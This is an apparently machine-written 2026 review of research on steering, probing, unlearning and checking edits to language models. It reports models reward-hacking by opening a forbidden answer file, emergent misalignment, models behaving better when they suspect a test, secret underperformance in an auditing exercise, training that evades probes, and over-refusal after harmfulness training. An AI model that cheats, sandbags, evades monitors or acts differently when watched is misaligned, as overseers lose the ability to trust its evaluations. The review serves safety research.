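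Steering against hallucination also made the models comply less often with harmful requests. On HarmBench, the success rate of attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the larger one. But the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, since the same models had attack success rates of only 20% and 48% after unsteered training on the sycophancy data. Preventative steering probably undid much of the damage from that dataset instead of making the models safer than they had been.

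With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and sometimes harmful. In Llama, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen model, it didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. In the best-known case, known as emergent misalignment, models trained to write code with security holes began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave such answers roughly 20% of the time in the original study.

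In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a remedy called concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers first look for directions that seem to represent the unwanted lesson, either with a sparse autoencoder or among the directions along which activations vary most. They then remove these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Nothing the network writes along them at the point of removal can affect its answers, so training doesn't push the network to write there. The method steers the model only during training. Afterwards the model runs without the removal, so the lasting change comes from ordinary gradient descent.

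According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. Because the training data stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that an internal intervention can change what a model generalises from its data.

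Other methods now compete with concept ablation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that removes directions from the gradients instead of the activations. A 32-billion-weight coding model trained this way gave no misaligned answers on two tests and scored 92.3% on the coding task, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method did better than both versions of concept ablation on misalignment and the coding task.

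A much simpler option is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models every five steps and found that they had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. Concept ablation gave a better trade-off, but developers must find the right directions again for every new model. For those without the tools to do so, stopping early seems the obvious thing to try first.

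A model can score low for misalignment on the usual questions and still be misaligned on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. That repair used ordinary training, but a model trained with concept ablation could have the same problem.

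### Rewarding the right method, not only the right answer

Training usually rewards a right answer however the model reached it, so a model can be rewarded for cheating. In November 2026 Goodfire, a company that makes tools for studying networks' internals, published a way to add rules about how a model reaches its answers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this mechanistic shaping in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Some rules concern what a model expresses, such as harmful content, and others concern what it relies on, such as an applicant's gender when it scores a résumé.

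The cheating experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The exact target was in a second file, which the instructions told the model not to open. A correct answer on attempt *n* earned

*r* = 0.8 + 0.2/*n*,

or 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second, so peeking at the file paid.

Fel's team took a direction associated with cheating at layer 19 and measured the highest reading along it in each attempt at the puzzle. They rescaled these readings within groups of 32 attempts to get a score *s*, and trained the model on

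*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*,

with λ at most 0.4. An attempt with stronger internal signs of cheating than the others in its group therefore earned less, even if its answer was correct. The team then tested the trained models on chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden answer file but had played no part in the training.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Opened the file (numbers) | Solved honestly (numbers) | Opened the file (chess) | Solved honestly (chess) |
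|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| With the internal score | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–71% |

Two controls make the result more convincing. In one, training with a random direction led to as much cheating as ordinary training, so the choice of direction mattered. In the other, the team discarded every attempt that opened the file and updated the model on the rest, which stopped the cheating in only one of three runs.

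A direct penalty for opening the file would have been a fairer comparison than discarding attempts. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent cheating, found that penalties work better than discarding bad attempts. Opening a forbidden file is also easy to detect without looking inside the model. Similarly, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that on another task, a probe detected cheating almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a simple check of the output.

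The target in the puzzle was also always the lowest number in the range, so once the model learned this, it could get full marks without cheating. Real tasks often have no honest method that scores as well as cheating, so the penalty would have to work against a stronger incentive to cheat.

The experiment on sycophancy is more impressive because nobody could find the problem in the data. The open model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains it to favour the better of two answers, but a language model acting as judge flagged fewer than 1% of those answers as sycophantic. A likely explanation is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo may learn this difference from the data as a whole.

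The team therefore penalised the model for relying on sycophancy. Let *s* be how strongly the model favours the preferred answer, *v* the sycophancy direction and *h* the hidden state. They added

λ × [(slope of *s* along *v*) × (*v*·*h*)]²

to the quantity that training tries to reduce. The slope measures how much the preference would change if the hidden state moved along *v*, and *v*·*h* measures how much of *v* the state contains. The penalty disappears if either is zero, so the model can stop using the concept or stop representing it.

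With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the model still gained nearly all the ability that the training normally gives. Preventative steering was the second-best method. Filtering the data reduced sycophancy but also reduced the ability gained, much as slower training would. The penalty also worked in OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion weights, the largest in the study.

Training a model too hard to avoid harm can make it less useful. Fel and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction, with an internal harmfulness score as the only reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both. Training Mistral on preferences from an outside judge lowered it only to 0.25. But training on the internal score also made Mistral refuse more harmless requests. It answered 67% of them, down from 91%,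 on a set not used to choose the final version. Longer training made the answers worse, with long moralising passages or repeated refusals.

An AI system can also choose which of a model's internal features to penalise. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays where every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. The classifier learned to detect the drain instead, and its accuracy on the hardest group of patients was 33.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 then picked out internal features that seemed irrelevant to the disease. In several cases, penalising the classifier for relying on them matched or beat the 56.0% accuracy achieved by training on balanced data.

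In all of this work, gradient descent makes every lasting change and the model's internals supply only the signal, so none of it is weight editing in the usual sense. The results are good evidence that signals inside a model can improve training, at least in models up to 32 billion weights. According to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the technique "could be a breakthrough", though Saphra had commented on the manuscript before publication.

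### Can training hide the signal?

Some researchers treat training against internal signals as taboo. If a probe detects cheating and training penalises whatever the probe detects, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by representing cheating in a form the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the model still cheats, but developers can no longer use the probe to catch it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because gradient descent favours any change that reduces the penalty.

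The effect of training on a probe's score depends heavily on how the score is used. Training can treat the score as a fixed number and make badly scored answers less likely. Alternatively, it can let the gradient pass through the probe, which also adjusts the weights so that the same answer would get a better score, in effect training the model to evade the probe.

The cheating experiment tested both. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. Otherwise it was between 87% and 90%. In every case, a new probe trained on the changed model was 97–98% accurate.

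The pattern was similar for harmfulness. Fel and colleagues measured how often a probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. Passing the gradient through the probe cut this rate from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates in Mistral it was 0.30, so the probe usually scored the safe answer as more harmful. A new probe still reached 0.83–0.87. When the original probe only supplied a reward, its rate stayed at 0.84–0.86.

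Fel's team argue from this that the concept usually moves rather than disappears, so developers can find it again. Their argument is only partly reassuring, because training a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which the researchers had because they knew what they were looking for. A developer worried about a subtler kind of deception might have no reliable examples, and might not notice that the old probe had stopped working.

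Updating the intervention frequently can make matters worse. In a small artificial network, the team removed an unwanted concept again every few steps as its representation shifted. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could detect almost nothing of the concept, but the network still used it almost as well as before. The network had combined the concept with other features as a product, which linear methods can't detect or remove. A more flexible probe recovered it almost perfectly. In the harmfulness runs, flexible probes found little that linear ones had missed, so this doesn't seem to have happened there.

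Scoring the text with a separate, frozen copy of the model is safer. Goodfire had done this in earlier work on hallucination, so that the model in training would not learn to evade the probe. In the chess test, a frozen scorer also gave the highest rate of honest solutions, 71%.

Freezing the scorer protects the monitor but doesn't make the score a good training target. The moralising answers, for example, came from training with a frozen scorer. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly in a tiny Qwen model, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to its reward. *Steering RL Training* also reports that models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors that scored them.

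On present evidence, a blanket ban seems too strong, but letting gradients pass through the only available monitor looks like a bad idea. Developers could use a frozen scorer, stop early and keep other probes out of training. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know whether this would be enough in long training runs on the most capable models.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

Leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one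 task, but the difference is large.

Anthropic has tried to measure the problem by steering models away from directions associated with being tested and repeating the tests. If the models behave worse, the original results may have overstated their safety. Steering used this way makes the test more realistic but doesn't make the model safer.

In February 2026, Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and effects elsewhere were limited. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting.

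Steering also reduced the model's written mentions of being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness, which matters because much of the awareness is unspoken. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method that translates Opus 4.6's activations into text. Signs of test awareness appeared in that text more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned being tested.

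Anthropic repeated the exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and added directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for pretending to be aligned. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, cooperation with misuse rose again, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with steering, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, reports that positive emotions in Mythos Preview reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, an effect a developer would be unlikely to discover by reading the model's answers.

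These experiments need better controls. gentic.news describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute that copied Anthropic's method and also steered with neutral vectors, built from contrasts unrelated to testing. The neutral vectors changed behaviour too, sometimes in opposite directions, and stronger steering did not always have more effect. Some of the changes Anthropic saw could therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the vector represents.

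There is less public evidence for the newest models, where the problem is worst. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports high test awareness in 43% of behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

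OpenAI has investigated the same question by changing models' written reasoning. In work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, it found that covert rule-breaking increased when remarks about being tested were removed and fell when such remarks were added. OpenAI also describes monitoring GPT-6 Astra's full record of reasoning and actions, and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

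Anthropic briefly planned to use steering in a released model. The system card for Claude Fable 5 said the company would use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI in a narrow set of cases. Anthropic would not have told users. It reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strong backlash, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

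## Does an edit remove a dangerous ability or only hide it?

Most attempts to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model only hide it, and a little further training brings it back. The best methods of 2026 are much better at preventing the ability from returning, at least in small tests. There is still stronger evidence for leaving the dangerous material out of the training data.

### The retraining test

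Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge or abilities. An unlearned model may fail questions about dangerous viruses because its weights no longer contain the answers, or because something stops it from giving them. An ordinary user might never notice the difference, but it matters a lot when other people can train the model further, as anyone can once its weights are public.

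Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a fact that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the true answer and *U*(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If it is zero, nobody could work out the year from the weights by any method.

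No one can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and make the model unlearn them all. Then they retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining leaves out the tested facts, so if the model gets them right again, they were still in the weights. As a check, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

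### Scrambling the hidden states

The best-known unlearning method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It picks a random direction *u* and trains the model to reduce the sum of two quantities:

‖*h* − *cu*‖² on hazardous text, and α‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on ordinary text.

Here *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is its value before unlearning, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. The number *c* sets how far to push the hidden state on hazardous text, and α sets how strongly to preserve it on other text. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, the hidden state for every hazardous token moves towards (6, 8), whatever the text is about, so later layers get little usable information. RMU targets the model's internals instead of its answers, though it uses gradient descent and so isn't a weight edit in the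 strict sense.

Li's team also built WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In one test on Llama 3 8B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, while accuracy on the general MMLU exam fell only from 64% to 59%.

But the formula doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge. The model only has to detect a hazardous topic and divert the hidden state. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a side effect consistent with this. In some unlearned models, words from the hazardous texts trigger bad answers to harmless questions that contain them.

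### How much comes back

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. They retrained the unlearned model and the original in the same way, then compared their accuracy. On facts learned in the original training, the unlearned model was at least 88% as accurate as the original with every method. This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that only guessed would already score well above zero, but 88% still means that most of the knowledge was there. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge, retraining brought back much of what RMU was meant to remove.

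Two of the three methods did far better on the invented birthdays, which the researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning. Facts learned this way may be easier to erase, so a test that uses them can make a method look more thorough than it is.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the biology questions. Retraining for at most 16 steps, on no more than 128 examples, undid every method that left the model usable. With RMU, the best attack raised accuracy from 26% to 57%. With representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, which had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, accuracy rose from 26% to 66%. With a method called TAR, it reached only 36%, but TAR had wrecked the model's ability to write open-ended answers. Some of the retraining used biology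 papers, so it could have taught the model something new, though 16 steps is hardly enough to learn a subject.

Retraining a model on unrelated material can restore a dangerous ability. The cyber defence survey cites work in which retraining on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with RMU. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text can revive forgotten content if its sentences are similar in form to the forgotten ones, even when they are about different people or things. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for its own purposes could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

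### Why it comes back, and the best results of 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions along which a model's activations vary most, and hardly touches the thousands of minor ones. Many different texts share the dominant directions, so almost any related retraining pushes them back. The team's approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses along one direction is

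1 − exp(−*k*σ²*t*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *t* is the number of retraining steps and *k* is a constant. If *k*σ²*t* is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Xiao's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before measuring unlearning progress, so training has to work on the minor ones. The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers to give outputs on hazardous text that are unrelated to their original ones. CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant directions out of each weight update.

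| Method | Hazardous biology after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The model in the last row does about as well as guessing, and it lost almost no general knowledge. This is the strongest result of its kind among the 2026 papers covered here. Most of the improvement came from CIR, though, and MCU barely helped on its own. On questions about computer security, CIR did better when combined with another method (28.5% after retraining) than with MCU (31.6%).

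The biology set has only 144 questions, and the held-out fifth is about 29. The team also used scores after retraining to choose how many directions to remove, and other choices gave scores from 24.2% to 36.7%. However, the full method held up in a harsher test, where the model scored 28.0% after being trained to restore its original activations.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed the rule for updating weights, and one version of the method produced a model that stayed close, throughout retraining, to one that had never seen the data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known methods it tested could prevent relearning once the range of training settings was wide enough. Some had looked resistant only because the retraining was too gentle. That paper came out three months before Xiao's, so it doesn't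 settle how MCU would do, but it is a good reason to distrust any result from a single retraining setup.

### Leaving the data out

A dangerous ability can't be hidden in a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filters first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. For the last stage of training, a gentler filter sent flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

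The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. This was a much harder test than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining could teach the model what it lacked. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking.

Filtering has a different weakness. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use the passage about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive material.

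These were fairly weak models, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to do harm. There is some evidence that filtering scales well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens because dropping whole documents also loses a lot of good text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights.

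Filtering requires the developer to decide what to leave out before training starts, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

### Copying the answers into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, offers a way to remove an ability from an existing model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that knew English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had only seen English. The two models' outputs became nearly indistinguishable, but when the researchers then trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

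This is the clearest evidence that testing a model's answers can't show whether an ability is gone. It also suggests unlearning first and then distilling the result into a fresh network, which copies the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting the hidden ability.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee's team also tried damaging the old one only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

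With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs this damage. More damage made the removal more lasting but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

Those results come from small models and involve languages and arithmetic. On the hazardous questions, the method slowed relearning in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model but lowered its MMLU score by nearly 5% on average. The team suspects they used too little data to repair the model.

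### Editing out memorised text

Models can also recite passages from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. In June 2026, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, introduced a true weight edit for this problem, with no gradient descent. Switching off a unit in an MLP layer would remove everything it adds to the hidden state. The edit instead changes *v*, the unit's column of output weights, so that the unit stops favouring the next word of the passage:

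Δ*v* = δ(*UU*ᵀ)⁻¹*u*

The column *u* represents that word in the model's output layer, *U* holds the columns for the whole vocabulary, and δ is the requested change in the word's score. Like MEMIT's formula, this is a least-squares compromise. It has very little effect for some words, so the method searches the passage for places where an edit will have more effect.

The team tested 634 passages that OLMo-7B, an open model, reproduces. After editing, they gave the model each passage's opening and generated 21 continuations in several ways. A passage counted as recovered if any continuation closely matched the original. The team's method, with up to five updates per passage, left 24.45% of passages recoverable, compared with 32.02% for REVS, an earlier editing method. REVS would have done slightly better if the team had checked only the continuation built from the most likely next words. REVS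 also did better on the three other models tested.

Single edits barely changed scores on ordinary language tests, but they damaged 19.31% of the model's correct predictions in other sentences that needed the same words, compared with 4.06% for REVS. Allowing 20 updates cut recovery to 2.05% but raised this damage to 53.34%.

The team then made 100 edits without restoring the model in between. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It started at 16.59.

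| Method | Passages still recoverable | Rise in perplexity | Change in factual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five updates per passage | 3.7% | 52.88 | −15.3 points |
| Twenty updates per passage | 0.3% | 255.17 | −16.2 points |
| REVS | 26.0% | 2.10 | −0.8 points |

After 50 edits with five updates each, perplexity had risen by only 1.30, so most of the damage came late. The damage also depended on the order of the edits, since the same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.51 in one order and by 107.65 in another. Some of the apparent success at 100 edits may be due to this damage, because a model that can barely predict text can't recite it.

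### What a developer can claim

After an edit like this, a developer can say that the model no longer reproduced most of the tested passages in 21 attempts when prompted with their original openings. Hakimi and colleagues say this doesn't establish removal. Their test misses paraphrases and doesn't check whether retraining would bring the passages back. Steering supports an even weaker claim because it doesn't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that such methods may suppress an answer while the model still represents the information.

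Passing the retraining test shows that retraining on related facts, over a stated range of settings, didn't bring back the held-out ones, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Their test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. Luo and colleagues found that unlearning one fact mostly failed to spread to related knowledge.

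O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject.

Hiding an ability may be enough if people can use the model only through the developer's service. Even then, retraining is a useful check. In 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, retraining brought back at least as much of the ability as the best of five methods that only changed the prompt, so it gives a cautious estimate of what users might extract. If the weights are public, a developer shouldn't say that an edit has removed a dangerous ability unless serious attempts at retraining have failed to bring it back, and should say how much retraining was tried.

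## How can an edit be checked before the model is used?

The most useful check is to run the edited model and the original on the same tests, first for the behaviour that should change and then for the behaviour that should stay the same. These tests can show that an edit works and that common failures are absent, but they can't rule out rare failures or behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Methods that examine a model's internals can't yet rule these out either.

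### Testing the target

A check should start with a test on held-out questions, because an editor who tries many edits on the same questions tends to keep one that scored well by chance. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, edited its own weights without gradient training. The model could try its edits on practice problems during a session. Before it submitted one, a separate program tested the edit once on reserved problems that the model couldn't read, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. It withdrew the edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on another 490 problems.

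An earlier session had no such check. Its edit gained 7.3 points on the problems used to find it but only 1.1 on held-out problems. Some of this gap may come from the held-out test's higher length limit, which left fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

Held-out questions usually have the same format as the practice questions, so testing on them can fail to show that an edit works in only one format. One edit by Claude Fable 5.1 had this fault, and accuracy fell to 13% when the wording of the questions changed.

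### Pairing the answers

In a paired test, both models answer the same questions with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices a model makes as it writes. For each question *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the edited model's share of correct answers minus the original's. With *m* questions, the mean difference and its standard error are

δ = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m*

SE = √[ ((*d*₁ − δ)² + … + (*d*ₘ − δ)²) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ]

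The standard error (SE) estimates how much δ would vary across different samples of questions. The range from δ − 2SE to δ + 2SE is a rough 95% interval for the true difference.

Suppose the original and edited models each answer four questions twice, and the edited model's average score on each question minus the original's is 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The mean difference is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.32, so the edit could easily have made the model worse. With 400 questions and the same proportion of each difference, the standard error would be 0.028 and the gain would be clear.

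Pairing helps because some questions are much harder than others. Difficulty affects both models, so most of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The formula also averages the answers to each question first, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Fan's team collected eight answers to each of 490 problems, giving the test 490 observations rather than 3,920.

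An average can hide damage, so the test should also count how many answers changed in each direction. In one of the 27B model's own tests, six answers went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, so eleven answers changed for a net gain of one. Running the original model twice with different seeds would show how many such changes happen by chance.

### Neighbouring and unrelated prompts

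The next tests check whether the edit changed anything it should have left alone. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) used two kinds in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. In the first, they asked the model about neighbouring facts. For example, if an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, they would ask for the native language of Montesquieu and other French speakers. In the second, they measured the model's perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to the edit.

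Measuring perplexity and asking about neighbouring subjects can each miss problems that the other reveals. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J on a new fact typically raised perplexity by only 2%, but it spoiled most answers about neighbouring subjects, as it had in Meng's tests.

An editing method that usually does little damage can also occasionally ruin a model. The median ROME edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity by less than 0.01%, and 95% of edits raised it by less than 0.04%. But four of the 1,000 edits wrecked the model, and the worst multiplied its perplexity by about 80,000. A trial of 100 edits would miss a failure this rare about two-thirds of the time, so each edit needs its own test.

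The same four edits also wrecked GPT-J. They concerned the locations or twin cities of places, and Caddeo and colleagues suggest that such facts are linked to too many others. But all four prompts begin with a one-word subject, such as "Chicago", and that could be the real cause.

Neighbouring prompts may also be too easy a test. When Gu and colleagues removed the penalty that ROME uses to protect what the model knows about a subject, the locality score after single edits fell only from 98.39% to 98.28%. Either the penalty does almost nothing for a single edit, or the score can't detect its effect.

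### Comparing all the probabilities

A model's top answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability for the next token *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the edited model's, then

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = sum over all tokens *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

The divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "Rome" from 0.1 to 0.4. The top answer is still "Paris", so an accuracy test would show no change, but the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23.

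The formula weights each token by its original probability, so it gives little weight to tokens that were very unlikely before the edit. If an edit raises a token from 0.1% to 5%, the divergence is only about 0.05, although the model now writes that token fifty times as often. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 0.15, so it's worth calculating both versions.

KL divergence also can't distinguish a harmful change from a trivial one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used it to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and mostly found differences in formatting.

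### Safety tests and controls

Steering for an unrelated trait can weaken a model's refusals, so developers should repeat their safety tests after any internal change. Those tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that the model ought to answer, and known ways around refusals. Forecasts of steering's side effects can help developers decide which other behaviours to test first.

Safety tests work poorly on a model that behaves differently when tested. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which secretly underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

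Controls test the explanation for why an edit works. The simplest control is a random edit of equal size to the same weights. If it works as well as the real edit, the explanation is probably wrong. Results vary between random edits, so one is not enough. Edits of equal size can also disturb a model's output by very different amounts, so a stricter control would also match the real edit's KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text.

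It also helps to test parts of an edit separately. In a copy of the 27B model, Fan's team overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which cut accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy. It found the bad matrix and capped its extreme weights, but it also capped weights in 19 healthy matrices. The whole repair brought accuracy back to 33.0%, while the change to the bad matrix alone brought it back to 55.0%, so the other changes had lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's own paired test had shown 16 answers going from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. This test could not reveal the harm because the damaged copy had no right answers that the extra changes could turn wrong.

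### How rare a failure can testing find?

If a model fails on a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model used a million times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

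The limit is approximately 3/*n*. To lower it to one failure a day at a million daily uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the developer can't establish that from the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. People who try to break a model choose the inputs most likely to make it fail, and they may find a failure that millions of ordinary tests would miss. A developer would need a formal proof to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

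### Searching around the edited fact

People who write tests can include only the neighbouring facts they think of. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Beyond Local Edits* with EVK-Bench, a test that searches around an edited fact without writing new sentences.

EVK-Bench checks an edit by comparing the original and edited models on inputs close to the edited fact. To make these inputs, it converts the prompt used for the edit into embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the model's first layer. It then adds small random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. Most of the results match no actual sentence. The benchmark runs 6,000 of them through both models and measures the cosine similarity between the models' final hidden states. A second score makes the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. An unedited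 model scores 100 on both.

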